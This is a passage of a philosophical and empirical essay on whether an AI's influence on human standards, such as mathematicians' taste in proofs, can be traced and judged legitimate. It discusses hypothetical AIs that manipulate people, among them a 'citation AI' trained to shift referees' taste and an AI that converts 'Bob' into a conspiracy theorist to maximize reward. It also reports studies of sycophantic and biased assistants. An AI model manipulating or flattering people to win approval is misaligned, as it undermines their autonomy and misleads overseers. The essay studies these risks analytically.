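In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a predicted 33%. Dividing the 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts predicted not to contain the word shows that at least 25% were AI-edited. If the set of words is well chosen, nearly every AI-edited text contains at least one of them, so this minimum comes close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to the full text of 1.2 million papers and estimated that 89% of those from December 2025 showed signs of AI assistance.

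The method uses writing from before ChatGPT to predict later human writing, and Holzwarth and colleagues say that this prediction gets less reliable over time. People who read a lot of AI prose may start to copy it, while others avoid words that would make them look like chatbot users. So the baseline for human writing becomes less accurate as AI's influence on human writers grows.

These studies also measure how AI changed texts, not how it changed the people who wrote them. An author can accept "delve" from a chatbot without ever using the word in her own writing. Kobak and colleagues say their method can't distinguish these effects or tell one company's chatbot from another's.

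### From writing to speech

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied speech, where people can't paste in a chatbot's words, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They have since extended the study to podcasts published up to April 2026, using a classifier to pick out 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation.

To estimate how popular "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, researchers built a synthetic control, a blend of words that ChatGPT doesn't favor. They chose the blend so that its popularity rose and fell with that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then used its later popularity as the estimate. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the synthetic control predicted. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts,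 while sports podcasts showed a slight decrease.

Of the 36 words ChatGPT favored most strongly, 28 became more common. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis using each of 28 earlier months as a hypothetical release date for ChatGPT, and found no comparable rise. A slow trend already under way for years would probably have shown up in those tests.

They backed this up with an experiment on 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that followed hidden instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The chatbot's word was assigned at random, so an existing resemblance between the players' vocabulary and the chatbot's can't explain the difference. Only 15 people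 noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. A single short session can't show that the habit lasts for months, but the experiment makes the podcast result much easier to believe.

Other studies support the same conclusion, though their designs are weaker. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that in most of the languages it covered, words that AI overuses became more common in news writing after ChatGPT's release, while matched words did not. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in the use of such words in unscripted spoken English. According to the paper, firm proof would require following speakers over time and recording how much AI-generated language they encountered.

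Yakura and colleagues were lucky that, for about 18 months, millions of people used a single dominant model with unusually distinctive word choices. They say attribution is harder now that many models from many companies compete. "Delve" has also become less popular. In the last six months of their data, it appeared in 15% fewer science and technology episodes than the synthetic control predicted, probably because people had learned to associate it with AI and because newer models use it less.

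### The judges who studied economics

An overseer wants to trace changes in standards rather than in single words, and one study of American judges comes much closer to doing that. In 1976 the law professor Henry Manne began running an intensive economics course of about two weeks for federal judges. Almost half of all federal judges had attended by 1999. Critics objected to its corporate funding, but neither they nor its defenders could show how the course affected the judges' rulings.

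In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu measured the course's effect on judges' decisions, using published opinions from the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences from the district courts. Because judges attended in different years, the researchers could compare each judge's decisions before and after the course, and use judges who hadn't attended by then to allow for changes that affected everyone. Just comparing judges who attended with those who didn't could have been misleading, because judges who already liked markets might have been keener to go.

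After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They also reached more conservative decisions in economic cases, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed longer prison sentences. A judge could still have chosen to attend in a year when her views were already shifting. Ash, Chen and Naidu argue that this timing matters little, because the course attracted judges of all backgrounds, regularly had more applicants than places and admitted them in the order they applied.

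An earlier draft of the study reported that the ideas spread to colleagues. Judges who had never taken the course used more economic language after sitting with judges who had. This kind of spread makes simple comparisons between the two groups understate an influence. The researchers could measure it here because appeals courts assign judges to panels more or less at random, so chance largely determined which judges sat with someone who had taken the course.

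The course affected what the judges treated as a good reason for a decision, so their new habits count as a change in standards. A determined investigator can therefore trace a diffuse change in standards to its source. But the 2022 version of the study appeared 46 years after the first course, when many of the judges had retired or died and their opinions had become precedents for other courts.

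### What made attribution possible

Professional Go had the features these successes shared. Engines became available at a known time, centuries of games were on record, and Korean Army players without access to the engines provided a comparison. A change in mathematicians' taste would lack most of these features.

| What the investigator needs | AI-favored words | The judges' course | Taste in proofs |
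|---|---|---|---|
| A date when exposure began | November 2022 | The year each judge attended | None, if the AI's share grows gradually |
| A sign that points to the source | "Delve" and similar words | Economic language | Terseness, which could come from many sources |
| Records from before | Abstracts and podcasts | Published opinions | Old papers, but few records of how people judged them |
| A comparison without the exposure | Words that ChatGPT doesn't favor | Judges who hadn't yet attended | Hardly any, since anyone can read the papers |

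The missing date may be the worst of these problems. If the AI's share of the canon rises by five percentage points a year for two decades, the overseer has no particular month after which to expect taste to change. She can't run the analysis on false dates either, because she has no true date to compare them with.

The AI might accidentally label its lemmas in an odd way that people pick up along with its style of proof. The overseer could then check whether taste has shifted most in the departments where the labels are most common. But departments that already liked terse proofs would probably read more of the AI's papers and pick up more labels. The labels would show where people have read the AI's work, but she would still have to work out whether it changed their taste or they would have favored terse proofs anyway.

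Liapis and Panagopoulos arrange the possible effects of AI on language as a ladder, with words at the bottom, then stock phrases and templates, then ways of framing and arguing, and finally concepts and the inferences people draw with them. They find substantial evidence of effects on words and none yet of effects on concepts. A standard of explanation surely belongs near the top. They also suggest signs that a habit has become a norm, such as reviewers correcting work toward it or style guides requiring it. A style guide's publication date would help the overseer, but most of the drift may be over by the time a journal adds the new standard to its guide.

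So the claim that diffuse change is hard to trace to a source is too strong as a general rule. It is much more plausible for changes in taste, at least when nobody has prepared to investigate them.

### Preparing for the investigation

An AI developer or a mathematical society could supply much of what is missing. Staggering the AI's release, as was done with the judges' course, would be the most informative step. Suppose the developer randomly picks 20 of 40 subfields, publishes the AI's proofs in those now, and waits five years before publishing in the rest. In the drift model, the first group would reach about 0.28 by the end of the wait, while the others would still be at 0.2. With 100 mathematicians surveyed in each group, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors. If a third of the shift spreads to the waiting group through shared seminars and students, the difference falls to 1.8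 standard errors, and the overseer would have to survey about 400 in each group to get clear evidence. She would also need many subfields, because one influential editor can change the taste of a whole subfield.

Staggered release would make half the subfields wait years for correct and useful proofs, so a developer with competitors would be unlikely to adopt it alone. The developer could more easily produce every proof in a terse version and an explanatory version, and randomly assign each reader to one style. A year later, researchers could compare what the two groups ask for when they referee other people's papers. The comparison would show whether the AI's style affects its readers, but not what mathematics would have been like without the AI.

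The departments that keep working in the old way could serve as a comparison group as well as preserve the old standard for later use. They shouldn't simply be the departments that dislike AI most, or the overseer would again confuse influence with resemblance. She could ask for volunteers and draw lots among them. Even so, a department that knows it is meant to preserve explanation might start to exaggerate it, as some speakers did in the other direction when they gave up "delve". Its students would also have to compete for jobs with people who had used AI for years.

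Recording each producer's share of the canon would take less work. For each field and year, a society could count how many of the reading-list, most cited and prizewinning papers came from each AI system. The overseer could then check whether taste changed earliest in the fields where a producer's share rose earliest. If taste changed before the share rose, the field may have welcomed the AI because it already liked terse proofs. These records would miss habits that people pick up and pass on in their own papers, a problem Liapis and Panagopoulos warn of with disclosure rules that apply to documents, but the overseer could still use them to decide where to look.

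All these designs need evidence of what mathematicians valued at the start. Old papers are easy to find, but referee reports, hiring letters and the reasons behind prizes usually stay confidential or disappear. Journals could seal their referee reports for 20 years and then open them to researchers. This would cost little, but journals can't do it for reports they have already thrown away.

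## Why practitioners' approval is weak evidence of legitimacy

An overseer who can't trace the change in standards to the AI could ask mathematicians what they think of it. If nearly all of them sincerely say that proofs are better than they were twenty years ago, an outsider's worry seems presumptuous, because the mathematicians know more about proofs than she does and have to work under the new standards.

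Practitioners' endorsement is evidence that a change is legitimate only if they would have been less likely to endorse an illegitimate one. If they would be equally likely to approve either way, their expertise doesn't make their approval informative, just as a knowledgeable food critic who praises every restaurant doesn't help anyone choose where to eat.

### Putting numbers on approval

Suppose the overseer starts with even odds on whether a change is legitimate. She thinks mathematicians would approve of a legitimate change with probability 0.9 and of an illegitimate one with probability 0.3. If they approve, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the change is legitimate:

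0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose that the influence that changed the standards also changed the taste by which mathematicians judge them. This raises the probability that they approve of an illegitimate change from 0.3 to 0.85. Given their approval, the probability that the change is legitimate is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.85), or about 0.51, barely above the 0.5 she started with.

| | Taste not shaped | Taste shaped |
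|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval if the change is legitimate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of approval if it is illegitimate | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Probability of legitimacy after approval | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Probability of legitimacy after disapproval | 0.13 | 0.40 |

Shaping also makes disapproval weaker evidence of illegitimacy. Without shaping, mathematicians would disapprove of an illegitimate change with probability 0.7 and of a legitimate one with probability 0.1, so disapproval would favor illegitimacy by 7 to 1. With shaping, the probability that they disapprove of an illegitimate change falls to 0.15, and the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1. Disapproval is then unlikely whether or not the change is legitimate, and many of the people who do complain would have complained about any change.

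The numbers are invented, and a real overseer wouldn't know how much a change had shaped practitioners' taste. If she thought an illegitimate change had a 50% chance of shaping taste this much, their approval would leave her about 61% confident that the change was legitimate.

Asking more mathematicians doesn't solve the problem if they all learned their taste from the same papers. If ten mathematicians with unshaped taste approved independently, each approval would triple the odds of legitimacy, and together they would multiply those odds by 59,049. But ten approvals from mathematicians who learned from the same papers are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, because the first makes the rest predictable.

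Even a careful, sincere mathematician has to use her own taste to decide whether standards have risen.

### Approval that power produces

Political philosophers have long worried about governments that cite their subjects' acceptance as proof of their right to rule. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, replies that people "can be drilled by coercive power itself into accepting its exercise". Under his critical theory principle, acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance. He treats justifications of racial and sexual hierarchy as easy cases. Those at the top had obvious reasons to believe them, and those below often accepted them because of the hierarchy itself.

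The AI mathematician coerces nobody, so the principle doesn't strictly apply to it. But Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, interprets the principle as a test for circular reasoning. A ruler who brainwashes people and then cites their support is using his power to justify his power. Defending the AI's place in the canon by citing a taste that readers acquired from that canon would be circular in the same way, even without coercion.

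Williams says the hard part is deciding what counts as "produced by" power. Any government that runs schools has some effect on what its citizens think of it. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes Williams's proposed test, which is whether people would still accept their rulers if they weren't subject to force. The equivalent question for mathematicians is whether they would approve of the new standards if the AI hadn't supplied so much of the canon. The overseer can't observe what they would have approved of in that case, for the same reason she can't observe how much the AI influenced them.

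Aytac objects that the principle rejects too much. Some people accept a state's authority because its power over others is part of their identity, as a patriot might be proud of an empire. The state's power produces this acceptance, but the state doesn't dominate the patriot. A young mathematician could similarly approve of machine-checked proofs partly because she is proud to belong to the generation that made errors rare. Nobody has wronged her, so Aytac seems right that such acceptance needn't indicate domination. Her approval is still poor evidence that the change was legitimate, because she would probably feel the same pride if the change were illegitimate.

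Such acceptance has no weight under Williams's principle, whereas under the evidential argument it only loses weight, and loses more the more likely the influence made it. An overseer can therefore use the evidential argument without determining exactly which approvals the influence produced.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences, because they adapt to what a person can get. In his 1982 essay *Sour grapes*, he asked why satisfying people's wants should be the criterion of justice when a process that "preempts the choice" may have shaped those wants. By that criterion, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he no longer wants them.

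The difficulty is most severe when people's preferences adapt without limit, because then, according to the preface to Elster's book *Sour Grapes*, "whatever we do will satisfy them". Practitioners would be as likely to approve an illegitimate change as a legitimate one, so their approval would give an overseer no evidence of legitimacy.

If the journals in a mathematician's field stopped accepting sixty-page papers, she might react as the fox did to the grapes and decide that such papers had always been self-indulgent. That would be more comfortable than continuing to want to write them. She could in principle remember that she once wanted to write long papers, but her students would have no such memory because they never wanted to.

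The preface also contrasts the fox, whose desires change through a process that works "behind his back", with a Buddhist, who sets out to change what he wants. A mathematician who studied the case for shorter proofs and then trained herself to write them would be more like the Buddhist. The overseer should give her approval more weight than that of a colleague who can't say when or why his taste changed.

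### Oxford and Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to do graduate work at Oxford instead of Harvard, mainly because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true because of what their words mean, from synthetic ones. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic, while "All bachelors are tetchy" would be synthetic if it were true. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, denied that truths could be sorted this way. Cohen worked through Quine's arguments and rejected them.

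Cohen later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he admits that he believes in the distinction, in some sense, because he went to Oxford, and he finds this disturbing. He argues from the principle that you lack good reason to believe something over a rival view unless you can justifiably think your grounds are better than the other side's. He couldn't think this about his own grounds, because he was fairly sure that Harvard students had learned as deep a case against the distinction as he had learned for it at Oxford.

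The argument doesn't undermine every belief that depends on upbringing. Someone who was taught that the earth is round might have believed it was flat if he had grown up among flat-earthers, but he can show that his grounds are far better than theirs. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) makes a similar point about Cohen's own case. If an impartial judge would find the Harvard arguments just as weighty, and each side is only more familiar with its own, then Cohen should lose confidence. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot discusses the milder view that people may keep such beliefs as long as they hold them tentatively. Cohen thought even tentative belief would be irrational if his argument worked, though he wasn't sure it did.

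A mathematician who says that standards have risen can apply the same test to herself. She would probably have said the opposite if she had trained in a department that prized explanation, so she needs grounds that people trained there would accept. She has such grounds for valuing checkability, because machine-checked proofs contain fewer mistakes, and mathematicians of every school dislike mistakes. She may have none for feeling that a page of motivation is padding. If a survey's only question is whether standards have risen, her answer will combine the two judgments. An overseer who asks for her reasons can weigh them directly, and the number of people who approve then matters much less.

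### Learning where a taste came from

Another approach is to tell people how their taste developed and see whether they still accept it. The philosopher John Christman proposed a test of this kind in 1991, and Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to how it was happening, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention
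- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception

Suppose the overseer tells a referee that her habit of asking for the checkable file comes from an AI's papers, and that the AI writes tersely because its developer found correctness easier to reward than explanation. She might say the habit is good wherever it came from, or she might feel a bit foolish for having treated a developer's convenience as a mark of quality.

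The result could depend on when the overseer asks the referee. Christman's first condition is about whether the person would have resisted while the desire was developing. At that time the referee still had some of her old taste and might have minded losing it. If the overseer waits until the change is complete, she will judge its history by her new taste and is much more likely to approve.

This is an old difficulty for theories that define autonomy by reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), critics object that a manipulated or oppressed person's judgments about her own desires may be "just as tainted" as the desires. If she has to check those judgments by further reflection, the checks never end. Christman's conditions are partly meant to stop this regress by requiring the reflection itself to be undistorted.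 The overseer would then have to find out whether the AI's influence had distorted that reflection.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues, who define influence by comparing a person's history with and without the AI, give an example in which approval comes too late to help show that the influence was legitimate. An AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob wants the AI never to show him any, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If it does show him some, he becomes one and wants it to keep showing them, even if he were to stop believing them. The two versions of Bob disagree about how the AI should treat either of them.

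Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. If doing nothing counts as zero, an AI that maximizes the total of his ratings will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it has at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the AI maximizes only his final rating, one step is enough, because he has already been converted when he gives that rating.

If surveyed, Bob would say he was satisfied, but most people would think his satisfaction worthless. Carroll and colleagues point out that this reaction depends on the story, not the mathematics. Suppose a student dreads topology, but her teacher makes her study it, and she comes to love it and wants more. Her ratings could be identical to Bob's, but her later approval seems like a good reason to think the teacher was right. An overseer who knew only the ratings couldn't tell the two cases apart.

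Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that a designer might give an AI when people's values can change. The objectives differ in which values they use to judge what the AI does.

| Objective | Whose values count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each moment | The AI often gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's values at the end | Any influence is fine if it ends in approval |
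| Initial reward | The person's values at the start | It can lock those values in, or leave the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those values, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's current values, which the AI must let develop as they would have without it | The AI can often do little or nothing |
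| Myopic reward | The person's current values, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable, and may still gain from influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose them, and the AI may still move people away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

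Final reward gives the AI the most freedom, which Carroll and colleagues call "carte blanche". They think it resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare finished answers. Without special measures, a chatbot could learn to win approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Carroll and colleagues show that relying on people's initial values can fail, though it seems safer. In one example, Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, so the AI will keep him one and will convert him again if he recovers. In another, adapted from Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would dislike the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every day as a poet at −10.

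ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, is the most cautious. It lets the AI influence a person only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition.

All eight objectives therefore either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious. The examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would in practice. Carroll and colleagues also note that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values should count.

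For the mathematicians, using final reward means asking them after twenty years whether they like the new proofs. Using initial reward would mean judging the AI by the standards they had when it started publishing. This would penalize the AI for every change in their taste, including any they had good reason to make.

### Do people notice?

Approval would be better evidence if people could tell when something had influenced their judgment. Psychologists have tested whether they can.

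In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two women's faces they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. People gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, and according to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, these did not differ significantly from reasons for real choices in features such as certainty and emotion. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness, and later found it in moral and political opinions. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*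 (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) adds that people may come to prefer the option they had rejected.

If people can be this wrong about a choice they made seconds ago, a mathematician's fluent defense of her taste is poor evidence of where it came from. But Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice when their choice is swapped and don't mention it. They showed 41 people pairs of photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time and could correctly identify 84% after the researchers revealed the trick. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including many they hadn't mentioned.

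Ten people never objected to a swap at the time, but afterwards they could identify an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen, and nine had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. A second experiment used faces, as the original study had. About a quarter of its swaps went unreported both at the time and afterwards, so some people probably do miss them.

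Grassi and colleagues' results make people seem more aware of their own minds, but also give the overseer another reason to distrust public approval. A mathematician who misses explanatory papers might praise terse ones in her referee reports because she assumes that everyone now expects them. The overseer should at least ask practitioners in private. However, neither study resembles a change of taste over twenty years, because people in both had a definite choice to remember.

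In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions favored one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The researchers thought the shift in opinion was probably temporary. In a later session, which 1,469 people completed in a median time of 109 seconds, they explained the experiment and invited comments and concerns, but this doesn't show whether anybody's opinion moved back.

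*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, tested the effect of warning people about an assistant's bias. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, opinions again moved toward the assistant's side, and most people didn't notice the bias. Warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. This suggests that telling people about an influence is not enough to restore the value of their approval as evidence.

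People may also like a tool that influences them badly. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies how AI changes readers' impressions of a writer and her opinions, and whether developers can reduce these distortions without making people like the assistant less. If they can't, users' preferences will favor the distortion. A study by Cheng and colleagues, summarized in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, found a similar conflict with flattering answers, which made people less willing to take responsibility and repair their quarrels but also made them trust and prefer the AI more.

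Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how a small bias can grow. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sad, but people called 53% of all sets sad. An AI trained on their answers called 65% sad.

A new group of 50 people then did the task with this AI. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. Before working with the AI, they had called 49.9% of sets sad. In the last block of trials with it, they called 61.4% sad before they saw its answer, so they had learned its bias and weren't merely copying its answers. When people did the same task with other people's answers, their judgments didn't become more biased.

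In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots were traveling to the right. Each person worked with an accurate algorithm, one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one that made random errors. The accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate, and the biased one made them more biased. The two effects were about equally large relative to people's starting points, but people said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

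A mathematician might make the same mistake by remembering what the AI's proofs taught her about rigor but overlooking how they affected her patience for explanation. Glickman and Sharot could identify the bias because they knew how many dots were moving right, but no one can measure how much explanation a proof should have.

### If all taste has causes

One could object that if approval is weak evidence whenever a person's taste has been shaped by others, then everyone's approval is worthless and nobody could call any change legitimate. Every mathematician got her taste from somewhere, whether from teachers, books or rivals. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that individual minds and their culture shape each other, which suggests that no mathematician has an unshaped taste to consult.

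The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* explains that autonomy can't require people to create their values from nothing, because then nobody would be autonomous. It need only require the capacity to assess one's values critically, and a mathematician who prefers terseness may have that capacity in full.

The evidential argument is consistent with all of this, because it doesn't imply that approval is defective just because it has a cause. A juror's belief that the defendant is guilty has causes too. It is good evidence of guilt if the trial would have led her to a different belief about an innocent defendant, but poor evidence if the prosecution chose everything she heard. Similarly, the strength of practitioners' approval as evidence of legitimacy depends on whether they would have approved even if the shift had been illegitimate.

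Ordinary education usually leaves some room for people to disapprove. A student has several teachers who disagree with one another, reads books from other periods and can change supervisors, so some students will notice if a teacher has terrible taste. Suppose this education raises the probability that people approve of an illegitimate change from 0.3 to 0.5. Their approval would then make the probability of legitimacy 0.64, which is still useful evidence. A dominant producer can make people much more likely to approve of an illegitimate change, because the other teachers and the newer books draw on the same canon. A mathematician's ability to criticize her standards doesn't help much if she has nothing to compare them with.

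So the difference between teachers and the AI is one of degree. If a single school trained every mathematician in a country, that country would have the same problem without any AI. The objection is also partly right, since graduates' praise for their own education is weaker evidence than it seems. Many people speak warmly of bad schools, which is one reason governments inspect schools.

Brian Barry raised a related objection to Cohen. He imagined two people who disagree about how good a play is, each with reasons that both admit are inconclusive, and saw nothing irrational in this. Cohen answered that each can comfortably keep his view if he thinks his own judgment is better, but that keeping it seems odd if both agree that only their backgrounds differ. Barry seems right that people may keep a taste they can't prove correct, and a mathematician needn't give up terse proofs because she learned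 to like them from an AI. But she shouldn't cite her liking for them as proof that the AI's influence was legitimate.

### Approval that keeps its weight

Practitioners' approval is still some evidence of legitimacy. In the example with shaped taste, it raised the overseer's probability that the change was legitimate from 0.5 to 0.51, and would have raised it more if the shaping had been milder. Sincere approval also makes some kinds of illegitimate change less likely, such as journals forcing a style on unwilling authors. And mathematicians have a claim to run their own practice even when their approval proves little about how its standards changed.

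Approval is much stronger evidence of legitimacy when it comes from people whom the AI hasn't reached. They might be mathematicians who retired before the AI began publishing, or members of departments that kept working in the old way. They may dislike unfamiliar styles, so suppose they would approve of a legitimate change with probability 0.6 and of an illegitimate one with probability 0.2. Their approval would still triple the odds of legitimacy and bring the overseer's probability to 0.75. Their disapproval would be weaker evidence, at 2 to 1 against legitimacy. She should therefore give more weight to outsiders' praise of the new proofs than to their complaints. She would also have to check that they really are outsiders, since the AI can influence people who have never read its papers.

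Practitioners' approval can be stronger evidence of legitimacy when they know how the AI influenced their taste. Suppose an honest account of that influence lowers the probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.85 for a legitimate change and from 0.85 to 0.5 for an illegitimate one. If the change was initially as likely to be legitimate as not, approval after the account raises the probability that it is legitimate to 0.63. But if people who have heard the account still approve of an illegitimate change with probability 0.8, approval raises it to only 0.52. Experiments with writing assistants suggest that this could happen, so the overseer would need to test the account on a change she already knew to be illegitimate, to see whether people ever withdraw their approval.

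In 1967, members of the Congress for Cultural Freedom learned that the CIA had funded it, but its General Assembly defended the Congress's achievements anyway. That defense deserved more weight than the praise members gave before they knew about the funding, though they had their reputations to protect.

Finally, the overseer can ask whether the new proofs are good by standards that predate the AI. Mathematicians acquired those standards from earlier teachers and fashions, and some may have been bad. But the AI didn't produce them, so its influence didn't bias them toward its proofs.

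In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) offer a way to put such standards on record. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that it's unclear what aligning an AI with someone's preferences means once those preferences change. They would instead align each AI with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake. For example, mathematicians could agree in advance that students should be able to learn from an AI's proofs and adapt them to new problems. Later mathematicians could change that standard, but they would have to do so openly.

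The parts of a change with the best support are those that both the old and the new standards favor, which is roughly what ParetoUD requires. Mathematicians from before the AI and those trained on its papers would both welcome fewer mistakes in print. They would disagree about whether to keep the page of motivation, and counting how many people now call it padding would mostly measure how far the new taste had spread.

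## Whether influence through good work is persuasion or manipulation

The checks so far rest on the assumption that something might be wrong. A mathematician who likes the new proofs could reply that the checks find nothing because nothing is wrong. Nobody made her read the AI's papers. She followed the arguments, found them good and changed how she works, which is how mathematicians have always influenced one another. If a producer moves standards only by offering work that practitioners assess and find good, it is persuading them, and an overseer who tries to detect this is trying to detect an ordinary part of mathematics.

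Her reply fits a common definition of rational persuasion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes it as influencing someone "by offering reasons they can think about and evaluate", and a proof does this about as well as any other kind of writing.

But a proof only gives its reader reasons to believe a theorem, not reasons to think that proofs should be short or that a page of motivation is padding. A student who assesses the arguments in five hundred terse proofs may come to prefer terseness, perhaps without having assessed any argument for it.

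The mathematician could answer that people can see that something is good without being given an argument. A reader who notices that she checked a terse proof in ten minutes, when an older one would have taken a week, has a reason to like terse proofs. So her new taste may rest partly on merits she has seen for herself and partly on having got used to the style. Whether a producer manipulates people by getting them used to a style depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

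### What counts as manipulation

We can compare their accounts using the earlier example of two AIs that publish equally terse, correct proofs. In training, one was rewarded by a proof checker (the checker AI) and the other by later citations (the citation AI). The citation AI has learned that it does better when referees come to prefer its style, so only it aims to shift the standards.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that intentionally steers someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how she makes them. People can take persuasion and coercion into account because both happen in the open, whereas someone who discovers that she has been manipulated will "feel played". The checker AI has no intentions about anyone's taste, so on this account it isn't manipulating anyone. The citation AI signs its work, but its readers don't know that the style is meant to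 change what they like. If it also publishes hundreds of papers in that style because people tend to accept whatever looks common, it manipulates them, unless its developer announces the aim at the top of every paper.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that plenty of manipulation happens in plain sight. He borrows the example of a father who tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another of his examples, an expert in online marketing knows why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products, but they still make her wonder whether she should have children. If manipulation had to be hidden, whether a salesman had manipulated a customer would depend on whether the customer happened to notice. Klenk seems right. Warning people about biased writing assistants didn't stop the assistants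 from shifting their opinions, so an announcement at the top of every paper might change the verdict on the citation AI without changing its effect.

Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, it covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal messages, but a looser reading also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Jason Hanna's version falls in between. It requires someone to use nonrational means intentionally, and the other person to deliberate worse as a result. The checker AI again lacks the intention. The citation AI manipulates its readers if they come to like its style mainly through exposure and judge papers less well as a result. To apply this test, an overseer would already have to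 know whether terse proofs deserve their popularity.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it goes to something that matters less. On this account, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, even though he doesn't bypass Othello's mind. The ideals are the manipulator's own, so whether the citation AI manipulates readers depends on what it thinks of terse proofs. If it treats explanation as a waste of time, it is spreading what it takes to be good taste. If it has learned that explanation helps readers, but leaves it out because it gains more from readers who can do without it, it manipulates them. An investigator might find a clue in its working notes, such as long explanations that never reach the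 published papers. Noggle has since widened his account to cover pressure such as nagging, which neither AI uses.

### Manipulating people with good arguments

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that someone can manipulate you using only good reasons. Suppose a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he tries to win your trust by giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. You had good reason to trust him, and he never misled you about anything he said. But if you later read about his plan in his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you.

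In another of Gorin's cases, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming. She adopts whichever other policies are most popular, argues for them well and wins. Then she pursues emissions cuts that most of her voters oppose. Even if the popular policies were also the right ones, so that her voters had good reasons to support them, Gorin thinks she manipulated them. She chose her arguments for their effect, and good ones happened to work best.

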